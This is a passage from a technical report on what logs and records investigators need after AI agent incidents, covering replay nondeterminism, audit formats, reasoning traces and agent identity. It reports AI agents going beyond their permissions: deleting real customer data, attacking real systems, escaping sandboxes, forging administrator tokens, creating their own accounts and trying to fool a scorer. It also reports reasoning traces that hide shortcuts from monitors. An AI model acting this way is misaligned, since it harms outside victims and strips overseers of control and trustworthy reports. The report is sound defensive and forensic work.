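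The compaction entry reveals another cause. Suppose that at step 6 the agent read a database comment saying that customers imported from the retailer's old shop have no order history, but the summary of steps 1 to 10 left this out. When the agent wrote `cleanup.py` at step 38, its input contained the misleading wiki page but no longer contained the comment that would have corrected it.

### What each missing field would cost

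Removing one field at a time from these entries shows what each contributes.

| Field removed | Question it answers | What the retailer could no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | What text did the model receive? | Whether the wiki sentence was still there or compaction had removed it |
| Raw output | What did the model write? | Whether the model asked for the script or a parsing fault produced the call |
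| Model that answered | Which version was it? | Whether the problem began with the October 14 version |
| Settings | How had the operator configured the model? | Whether someone had changed the temperature before the run |
| System prompt hash | Which standing instructions applied? | Whether "ask before deleting data", a line in today's prompt, was there on November 3 |
| Tool definitions hash | How did the scaffold describe the tools? | Whether the description wrongly promised that the shell could reach only a test database |
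| Call as requested | What did the model ask for? | Whether the agent started the script or an employee did so in the same sandbox |
| Check and approval | Who or what allowed the action? | Whether the deletion broke the approval rule |
| Command as executed | What ran, and where? | Which version of `cleanup.py` ran, and on which database |
| Result, raw and as returned | What came back, and how much of it reached the model? | Whether the agent carried on after receiving the row count |
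| Error and attempt number | Did the call fail or repeat? | Whether an earlier attempt had deleted other rows |
| Compaction event | What dropped out of the input? | Why the comment from step 6 was missing at step 38 |
| Memory write | What will later runs inherit? | Whether a later run took the same faulty rule from this one |

Other systems can fill some of these gaps. The sandbox's operating system may have logged the command, and the wiki's edit history can show what the page contained that day. But only the scaffold and possibly the provider hold the model's output, and if neither keeps it, nobody can reliably regenerate it.

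### Why re-running the model cannot replace stored outputs

If a log stores only the model's inputs and settings, an investigator who runs the model again may get different outputs. The space saved would usually be small anyway, because an agent's outputs tend to be much shorter than its inputs.

A model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero removes this deliberate randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that hosted models' outputs still vary at this setting. The lab sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and got 80 different answers, according to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*.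 The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total:

*(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0*, but *0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1*

A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which can slightly change the results. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may change.

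*The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that a server whose output is repeatable for a given batch can still give a customer different answers to the same request, because the request lands in different batches. Willison quotes the lab as saying that servers without graphics processors have the same problem. To reproduce an output exactly, the retailer would have to know what other customers were sending to the provider at 19:07 on November 3.

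Two experiments measured the effect under controlled conditions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt through a small model, Qwen3-8B, at temperature zero. The output was the same when the prompt ran alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. In a batch of eight copies, it differed from token 58 onwards. This shows that changing the batch alone can change the output, but one prompt isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

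The other experiment shows that the differences can affect whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With 16-bit numbers (BF16), one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

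An agent run is harder to reproduce than a single answer because each output feeds into the next input. If each of the 41 steps up to the deletion had an independent 98% chance of coming out word for word the same, the chance of reproducing all of them would be 0.98⁴¹, or about 44%. The outside world has also changed, since the customer rows are gone and someone may have corrected the wiki page.

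Exact replay is possible for a company that runs its own model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that gives the same output whatever else is in the batch. The software slows the model by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for the lab's earlier version. An investigator could use such a server to check that nobody had altered a stored output. Detailed records would still be necessary, because the check requires the exact input and the same model, software and settings.

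Re-running a hosted model is still useful for testing causes. The retailer could send the input from step 38 a hundred times with the wiki sentence and a hundred times without it. If the model wrote a script like `cleanup.py` in 70 of the first hundred runs and 3 of the second, the sentence very probably mattered. These runs would show how the model tends to respond to that input, but only the stored output shows what it wrote on November 3. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to give investigators the complete logs after severe incidents, along with access to the same model version and runtime environment.

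### What the existing formats require

No existing format covers all of these fields. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the obvious starting point because standard monitoring tools can already read them, but they are still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved them to their own repository. Holloran reports that everything in it still has the status "Development" and that names can change. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, found no official release there as of August 21, 2026.

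According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the provider field and replaced separate events for each message with combined fields for the whole conversation. A log that spans the upgrade therefore has two names for the provider field and two structures for messages, which could confuse an investigator. Every entry should include its format version, like the `schema` field in the retailer's record.

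As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry requires only the operation type and provider for every model call. It also requires the requested model's name and the seed when they are available, but only recommends recording the model that generated the response. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires agent identifiers and versions only where they apply or are available. Tool definitions, like the rest of the content, are opt-in. According to Holloran, one environment variable, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, controls content capture and defaults to `NO_CONTENT`.

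Turning capture on may not preserve complete messages, because the conventions let software makers offer filtering and truncation, and Holloran warns that prompts can exceed the size limits of many monitoring systems. For production use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference in the trace, but its April text doesn't define a common way to write that reference. A hash of the content would work as the reference and would also let an investigator check that the stored text is the original.

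*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format designed for audits. It is a draft submitted by an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not a standard, and it expires in February 2027. Each log entry has 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and a hash that links the entry to the previous one. The model's name is optional.

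The draft's most useful idea is a mandatory field showing whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, any action that changes outside data needs one entry beforehand with the authorisation decision and another afterwards with the result. An entry written only afterwards cannot prove that anyone checked the action before it ran.

This field is reliable only if the recorder is trustworthy and correctly built, and an example in the draft shows how easily it can be wrong. An entry for a sanctions check is marked as written before the check ran, but it includes the check's duration of 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known beforehand. The outcome field also needs care, because "success" means that the action was allowed to proceed if the entry was written before it, but that the action was completed if the entry was written afterward.

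For an investigator, the draft's main weakness is that entries may contain only hashes of inputs and outputs, not the raw data. The retailer could use a tool call's hash to confirm a guess that the command was `python cleanup.py`, but not to recover a command it hadn't guessed, and guessing a whole model input would be hopeless. Sharif allows operators to keep the raw data in a separate system, linked by the entry's identifier, but describes this as a debugging aid. An operator that wants usable evidence under this format needs that separate store.

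*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al.) lists the information that investigators need but doesn't define a file format. It separates what belongs in an incident report from what developers should retain and share on request. The list includes items that the two formats lack, such as whether the agent gained access to a tool with the user's credentials, with the developer's, or through an account it created itself. It also includes change logs for the model and scaffold, and the tool's documentation as it stood at the time.

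| Information | OpenTelemetry | Agent Audit Trail | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model input and output | Opt-in | Optional, hash only | Retain in full |
| Model version | Answering model recommended | Optional | Include in report |
| Temperature and seed | Temperature recommended, seed mandatory if sent | No field | Include in report unless sensitive |
| System prompt | Opt-in | Configuration hash recommended at start of run | Retain |
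| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in | Mandatory, hash only | Retain |
| Command as executed | No field | No field | Partly, through scaffold logs |
| Errors | Type mandatory | Code and message mandatory | Retain, with causes |
| Human approval | No field | Optional override, separate escalation entries | Not listed |
| Compaction | No operation type | No event type | Not listed |
| Memory writes | No operation type as of April 2026 | No event type | Not listed |

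A team that already uses OpenTelemetry can keep the OpenTelemetry field names, send the full content to a separate store, and adopt Sharif's draft's paired entries before and after each consequential action. It will have to define its own fields for the command as executed, approvals, compaction and memory writes, and should publish the definitions inside the organisation so that an investigator who has never seen the scaffold can read them.

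## Recording evidence of intent

In an inquiry, an agent's intent is the goal that best explains its choices. Investigators list the goals the agent could have been pursuing, work out what each would have led it to do, and compare that with the log. The account deletion at the retailer fits several goals, such as removing test accounts or getting the table through the migration however it could. The agent's response to a sign that some accounts belonged to real people would help investigators distinguish between these goals.

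The law is concerned with what people and companies intended and knew, which the agent's goal doesn't establish. The agent may have followed its instructions while the person who maintained the wiki knew the page was wrong. The records therefore have to show who wrote each instruction, what warnings people received and when, and what they decided. Some of this evidence won't be in any transcript. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic explains that it trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. The company released the other version, which employees found more usable but which scored slightly worse on alignment tests. It now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. Anyone asking what the company knew would need the records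 of the release decision.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks evidence of an agent's goal by how little it depends on the model's own account of itself, with the strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead | What to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions received | What people or other agents told the agent to do | Vague or false instructions fit several goals | Each instruction word for word, with its author and time |
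| Information seen before acting | Whether the agent had notice of the risk | Text in the input may not have affected the choice | The exact input at each step, the origin of each document, and every compaction |
| Behaviour after a refusal or obstacle | What the agent gave up and what it kept pursuing | An agent with no way to stop looks determined | Each refusal as the model received it, all later attempts, and any attempt to quit |
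| Re-runs with one factor changed | Whether that factor affects the choice | They show a tendency, not what happened the first time | The full transcript, model version, settings and a copy of the sandbox |
| Reasoning trace | The reasons the model wrote down before acting | The model may leave out or rationalise its reasons | The raw text, or whatever the provider returns, labelled as such |
| Later statements to users | What the agent told people afterwards | The wording of a question can change the answer | The question, the answer, the time and the context the model still had |

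Investigators will often read the reasoning trace first, because it suggests goals to test. The ranking matters when the evidence conflicts.

The log needs to record who wrote each instruction because not all instructions come from the operator. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents gave each other assignments on their message board. Of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues had AI classify, 25 were acting at least partly on an assignment from another agent. Instructions can also be wrong or incomplete. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, and didn't specify which systems it could attack.

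An agent's response to an obstacle helps show its intent, because the agent has to choose what to do next. Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. To register an account, it needed an email address that PyPI would accept. Over more than a thousand actions, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. This persistence is hard to explain unless the model was trying to publish the package.

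An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the scaffold blocked the command. It tried to quit seven more times and eventually broke into another organisation's machine. A log without its attempts to quit would make this model look as determined as Mythos 5.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

The best argument for keeping reasoning traces comes from the July 2026 inquiry, which found that agents often stated their aims and said they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

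The traces also explained behaviour that investigators would have struggled to understand from the actions alone. Each agent had to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of secret data that proves it has broken into its target. Within hours, agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have got a perfect score by submitting it. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags they had obtained the wrong way, but OpenAI's evaluation had no such check.

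But the traces didn't always point to a single motive. Of the 100 agents, the AI tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. Some passages were so compressed that the investigators weren't sure what they meant.

The agents tried hard to falsify their tool calls but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If so, investigators can't assume that models trained differently will reveal as much in their reasoning.

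Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows what can happen when training does affect the reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty meant for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was mistakenly applied to the reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. An investigator who searched the reasoning for admissions would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts.

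Counting admissions would also have given the wrong trend. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop. A deployer cannot tell from its own log whether a provider has made a similar mistake. But if the log records the exact model version, investigators can connect an old incident to a later disclosure about that version's training.

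Other research supports both reading reasoning traces and doubting them. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), having one model read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, during coding tasks could catch cheating far more effectively than checking actions and outputs alone. However, a trace can become unreliable even when training doesn't penalize it directly. In a 2026 UK AI Security Institute study mentioned in *reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, KL penalties, a common training term that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, led to unfaithful reasoning. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

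Future traces may contain less of the model's reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Marcus warns in *Red Alert* (2026) that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Investigators would also have to rely more on actions and re-runs.

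### How Anthropic tested its models' explanations

The four incidents that Anthropic assessed happened during cybersecurity evaluations that required Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. In each case, a configuration error had left the model connected to the real internet. Mythos 5 published its package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and the early Opus 4.6 broke into the machine described above. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

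On July 30, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that the models repeatedly called the internet simulated in their reasoning. In September the company withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

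Anthropic tested how the models interpreted their evidence by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%. The models could recognise the evidence, but they interpreted it differently while pursuing the task.

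Anthropic also re-ran three of the incidents. It cut each transcript off shortly before a harmful action, edited what the model had seen or written, let the model continue many times, and had an AI grader count the results.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the server was real | Said the target might be real: about 11% before, 88% after. Acted outside the sandbox: about 45% both times |
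| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Upload by the original route fell to 0%, but 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Internal research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | Backed off: 5.5% before, 0% after |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that opened with a statement that the target was real | Backed off: 5.5% before, 100% after |
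| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing an established business | Acted against the company: 69% before, 67% after |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | Acted against the company: 69% before, 23% after |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | Acted against the company: 69% before, 0% after |

These results distinguish between explanations that look alike in a transcript. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, so more evidence of that made little difference, but it usually held back once it had a sign that it lacked permission. The technical signs changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did, so its stated belief in a simulation poorly explains the attack. It did, however, abandon the original route when the evidence was unambiguous.

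The models' answers to questions were even less stable. When asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. An investigator who questions an agent should therefore ask each question in more than one way and record the exact wording each time.

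An agent's reasoning can also mislead an AI that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitoring tools flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the tool flagged about 50%. Investigators who use AI to read transcripts should run the analysis both with and without the reasoning, and look into the differences. They still need the reasoning, because the same tool would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if the model had not written about the harm.

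Anthropic then built simulated scenarios to see how often different models behaved in these ways. One was a capture-the-flag task that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. In another set of tasks, the model had to probe or break out of its sandbox to succeed.

| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
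| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Such rates help an investigator judge whether a harmful run was a rare accident or typical of that version. They don't predict how often such runs would happen in ordinary use, because the AI running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed that the environment was simulated.

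Despite all this, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about re-runs, which are sensitive to how researchers set them up. This is a reasonable caution about any single percentage, but Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as 69% against 23%. This report ranks re-runs higher because they can provide such comparisons without relying on the model to explain itself.

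### Designing a re-run to test a motive

The retailer's investigators can use the same test as for the wiki sentence to check whether the deletion happened because compaction removed the database comment. They would run the model from step 38 a hundred times with the original input and a hundred times with the comment restored. Suppose the model writes a script that deletes real customers in 70 of the runs with the original input. If it does so in only 5 of the runs with the comment restored, missing information explains the deletion well. If it does so in 62, the agent may have intended to clear the rows whatever it knew.

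The standard error of the difference between two rates *p₁* and *p₂*, from *n₁* and *n₂* runs, is

*SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )*

For 70 and 62 in a hundred, the standard error is about 6.7 percentage points, so the 95% range for the difference runs from roughly −5 to 21 points, and the comment may have had no effect. For 70 and 5, the range is about 55 to 75 points. The formula treats the runs as independent, but runs that start from the same step share all the history before it. Investigators should therefore repeat the test from several steps instead of only adding runs at one.

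Investigators who edit a model's reasoning also need a neutral edit for comparison, because inserting any text may affect the model. When Anthropic began an internal research model's reasoning with a neutral sentence, the model backed off in 14% of runs, compared with 5.5% without the sentence.

An edit's effect also depends on its position. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The retailer's investigators should therefore also try the comment at step 6, where the agent originally read it, and let the model continue from there. For this they need either a copy of the sandbox and database from that step or simulated tool results. Simulated results are easier to produce, but may give the model reason to think the situation isn't real.

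Re-runs also require the original model. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. A developer that shuts down a dangerous model should still keep a secured copy that investigators can run in isolation. The re-runs need their own log of every edit, the number of runs, the grader's instructions and all the results, including those that don't fit the favoured explanation.

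### When the provider holds the reasoning

Many deployers cannot preserve a readable trace of the model's reasoning because the provider gives them only a summary and an encrypted version. With Gemini, the encrypted version is a "thought signature" that accompanies tool calls, according to a developer's forum post, *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*. The summary may omit an expression of doubt or a half-sentence that an investigator needs. The log should label it as a summary so that nobody later quotes it as the model's own words.

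The scaffold should save the encrypted reasoning exactly as it arrives, along with the provider's identifier for the request. The deployer can't read it, but the provider may be able to decrypt it or use the identifier to find its own copy. The deployer should therefore ask, before an incident, how long the provider keeps the raw reasoning and the keys, and who can request access. A contract can require the provider to preserve the reasoning for named requests as soon as the deployer reports an incident. It could also require a hash of the raw reasoning with every response, so that the deployer can check that a trace disclosed later is the original.

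If a provider won't hand over the raw text, it may let outside investigators read it under supervision. Wijk and colleagues read complete traces at OpenAI's offices, but the company allowed them to publish only thirty raw excerpts, so they paraphrased others. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts for an initial eight weeks, and to let its employees share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so others can test its interpretation. A small company whose database an agent has damaged is unlikely to get similar access by asking, and may need a contract, a regulator or a court order.

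Alternatively, the deployer can run an open-weight model on its own servers, which lets it record the raw reasoning trace and keep the same model version for re-runs. For tasks that could do serious damage, these advantages may justify using a somewhat less capable model.

The scaffold can require any model to include a short statement of purpose in each consequential tool call. The retailer's agent might have written "delete accounts with no orders, as the wiki defines test accounts", which a manager could have questioned before the script ran. The log should label this as a statement the model made on request and store it separately from any reasoning trace, because a model that omits its real reasons from its reasoning can omit them here too.

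## Recording who acted and on whose authority

To attribute an action, investigators have to connect it to the credential the agent used, the agent run, the model version, the parent agent that assigned the work, the person or policy that authorised it, and the organisation responsible. Different systems usually record these details, so each record needs an identifier that also appears in the next.

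The credential often breaks the connection, because many agents use their user's login. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of a web page that tricks an agent into exporting a customer list. The customer database and the security team's monitoring would both show an employee making an ordinary export at 2 a.m. A shared service account like the retailer's `app_svc`, by contrast, doesn't identify anyone. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

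### A chain from user to database

Suppose the retailer had divided the clean-up between two agents. The engineer, u-2207, gives the job to an *orchestrator*, an agent that plans work and assigns it to others. The orchestrator (run 7c1e) starts a sub-agent (run b03d), which deletes the 4,312 rows.

OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password, can carry all three identities. It uses tokens, which are digital passes that a program presents with its requests. An extension called *token exchange* (RFC 8693, published in 2020) lets an agent send the token issuer its own credential together with the user's token. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, the issuer returns a new token that identifies the user in a field called `sub` and the agent in a field called `act`. When the sub-agent repeats the exchange with the orchestrator's token, the issuer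 can put one `act` inside another:

```
{
  "iss": "retailer-login",
  "jti": "t-5520",
  "aud": "customers-prod",
  "sub": "u-2207",
  "scope": "customers.delete",
  "exp": 1793733600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "run-b03d",
    "act": { "sub": "run-7c1e" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` is the agent making the request, and the inner one is its parent. The token works only for the customer database (`aud`) and expires at 19:20 UTC (`exp`, in seconds since 1970). The database's log should record the token's identifier, `jti`, but never the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could then use the token.

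Under RFC 8693, services ignore the inner `act` when they decide whether to allow a request, so a missing parent causes no error. A sub-agent that borrows the orchestrator's token doesn't appear in the chain. *AIP* (2026) finds that the two main agent protocols, MCP for tools and A2A for communication between agents, don't record delegation either. The scaffold should therefore write its own entry whenever one agent starts another, with the parent's run identifier, the tool call that started the sub-agent and the full text of the assignment.

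The table compares this arrangement with one in which the sub-agent logs in to the database as `app_svc`.

| Link | With a credential for each run | With `app_svc` |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Database audit entry | Database audit entry |
| Credential | Token t-5520 | A password that the web shop, the maintenance job and the agents share |
| Agent run | Outer `act`: b03d | Unknown |
| Model version | Scaffold's entries for b03d | Recorded, but nobody knows which run to look up |
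| Parent agent | Inner `act` and the scaffold's start entry: 7c1e | Recorded, but not linked to the deletion |
| Person or policy | `sub`: u-2207, plus any approval | Unknown |
| Organisation | Token issuer: the retailer | Unclear if a contractor also uses the account |

With `app_svc`, investigators can match the scaffold's records to the database's entry only by time and content, even if those records are perfect. That may work for a deletion of 4,312 rows, but it would fail for a deletion of one row if the web shop removes a dozen rows every second.

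### A credential for each run

An agent has to prove which run it is before it can exchange tokens. SPIRE, a program that implements the SPIFFE standard for identifying running software, issues *workload identities*. According to *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), these are cryptographic credentials that the system renews automatically. A workload may be a whole container, however, so ten agents in one container could share an identity unless the operator registers each run separately.

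Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports a similar ambiguity in OAuth, whose users haven't always distinguished a piece of software's identity from one running copy's. The retailer's investigators need the copy's identity to find the run, and the software's identity to find other runs that may have the same fault. Neither identifies the model version, so the scaffold has to record it at each step.

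Each credential should expire when the task ends. Ordinary tokens work for whoever holds them, so a log entry with a run's token shows only that someone had a copy. Mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to a secret key that the sender must also have, but an agent that takes over its machine could still steal the key. A safer design keeps credentials in a vault outside the sandbox and gives the agent only a reference to them. The vault can then log which run used each credential.

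Some databases don't accept such tokens. If the retailer's database doesn't, the retailer could put a gateway in front of it. The gateway would check the token, open a session under a temporary login such as `run_b03d`, and record which token the login stands for.

### Tying an approval to the action

A hash can tie a manager's approval to the exact action approved. The approval system hashes a full description of the action when it shows the request to the manager. The gateway then hashes the action that is about to run, and blocks it if the two hashes differ.

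The description has to include everything that determines the effect. The command `python cleanup.py` isn't enough, because the agent could edit the script after the approval. Even an unchanged script might match more rows an hour later, so the description also needs the list of affected customers or at least a maximum number.

```
event: approval_granted
approver: manager u-0418
shown: 2026-11-03T19:05:12Z   decided: 2026-11-03T19:06:03Z
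action: sha256:77ac...   (text stored)
covers: script sha256:8d3e..., customers-prod, at most 4312 rows
run: b03d   expires: 2026-11-03T19:20:00Z   uses: 1
```

Payment systems are adopting this approach. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's signed authorisation contains a hash of the transaction. It also proposes a broader protocol whose credentials work only once, which stops an agent from repeating an approved action and lets investigators match each approval to exactly one action.

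The two times help show whether the manager read the request before approving it. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A manager who took 51 seconds may have read the description, but one who took one second almost certainly didn't. If a rule rather than a person allowed the action, the log should include the rule's version and the employee responsible for it.

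### The shared credential at OpenAI

Before the attack on Hugging Face, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, the package server. Agents used that credential to build their first message board, without having to exploit any vulnerability. A log entry under it could have come from any of those workloads, unless the server also recorded something that told them apart.

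Removing a shared credential improves attribution only if the server then requires an individual one. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, but this didn't give the agents individual identities. From July 8 they communicated through a part of the server that, as Willison notes, required no login. A day later they obtained anonymous access tokens valid for a year.

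The agents also created accounts for themselves. On June 26 they exploited a flaw that made the server issue an administrator token, then used the token to set up accounts named `karchive7dee-admin` and `minizfe78`. On July 20 responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. The log entry for a new account should include the run and credential that created it, so that investigators can trace the account's later actions to their source.

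On July 13, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens and forged an administrator token. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and forged another. The server accepted both, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the issuer created a token. If the issuer keeps a list of every `jti` it has issued, a forged token will be missing from the list unless it reuses a listed identifier. The June token would have been on the list because the server did issue it. To detect that kind of fraud, investigators also need a record of the request that led to each token.

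### How the two inquiries met

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an outside account on a platform it calls Organization 1. OpenAI reported the credentials to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same Organization 1 account.

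Both companies' systems had held matching identifiers for more than a week:

| Identifier | First appearance, by OpenAI's timeline | Where Hugging Face could match it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory hostname | OpenAI's own server | Its investigation of the attack |
| Outside sandbox that the agents used as a base | July 9, 03:32, on the message board | Logs it recovered from that sandbox |
| Organization 1 account | July 9, 18:59, first upload | Its investigation of the attack |
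| Hugging Face users' tokens | July 10, 09:41, on the message board | Its records of requests made with those tokens |
| Hugging Face's server credentials | July 11, 05:04, on the message board | Its list of replaced credentials |

With an index of what each run had touched, including credentials, OpenAI could have made a more useful check when it first contacted Hugging Face on July 17. ExploitGym agents were supposed to be isolated, so any request from one to Hugging Face would have stood out. Hugging Face could perhaps have asked about the hostname earlier, but OpenAI doesn't report when Hugging Face found it.

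Companies can exchange hashes of stolen credentials to compare them without showing each other the credentials. This is safe for long random tokens, which nobody can guess. Hashing doesn't hide account names or short passwords, because someone can hash likely guesses until one matches.

### What outsiders can see

An outside victim usually has only a network address or an account name to identify who acted, and either can be misleading. The agents sent many of their requests through the outside sandbox, a web testing service and a screenshot service, so the addresses in a victim's log could belong to companies with no part in the attack. The agents also connected the sandbox to Hugging Face's private network, which let them get around restrictions on outside traffic.

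Accounts don't reliably identify who acted either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that created several fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It also used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. In the same evaluation, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents followed them. An investigator relying on accounts alone could therefore mistake one agent for several people or attribute several agents' actions to a single one.

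Only the operator can trace a complaint to the run that caused it, so its index of runs should include the outside accounts that agents create. If many runs share one outgoing address, the log also needs each connection's exact time and source port, a number that distinguishes simultaneous connections from the same address. The operator can then match the complaint to a run, provided the victim also recorded the port.

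### Identifiers for agents, and the objections

Some researchers want agents to carry an identifier that outsiders can check. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) cites several designs, including AgentDID, a directory called the Agent Name Service, and a registry that ties each agent's identity to hardware. In August 2026, Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*.

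Flanagan objects that such identifiers could expose agents' users. When an agent books a flight, for example, its requests may reveal that the user has a medical condition and is traveling to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. No single service needs to know all of this, but a common identifier could let someone piece it together. She also points out that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

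Operators can reduce this risk by giving each run a different alias at each service:

*alias = HMAC(key, run identifier + service name)*

HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key. An airline and a hospital would receive unrelated aliases for the same run and couldn't match them, but the operator could use the key to trace either one. The airline and hospital could still link the requests if they had something else in common, such as an email address. A victim would also have to rely on the operator to have kept the key and be willing to answer.

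The other objection is spoofing, since anyone can copy an identifier sent as plain text. The agent therefore has to sign its requests, but an agent that gets hold of a signing key can forge tokens, as happened at OpenAI. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) also cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. A rogue agent can also omit its identifier and pose as a person, so a missing identifier isn't evidence that a human acted. Identifiers are therefore most useful for accidents, where the operator cooperates and the agent has no reason to hide.

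### Work on standards

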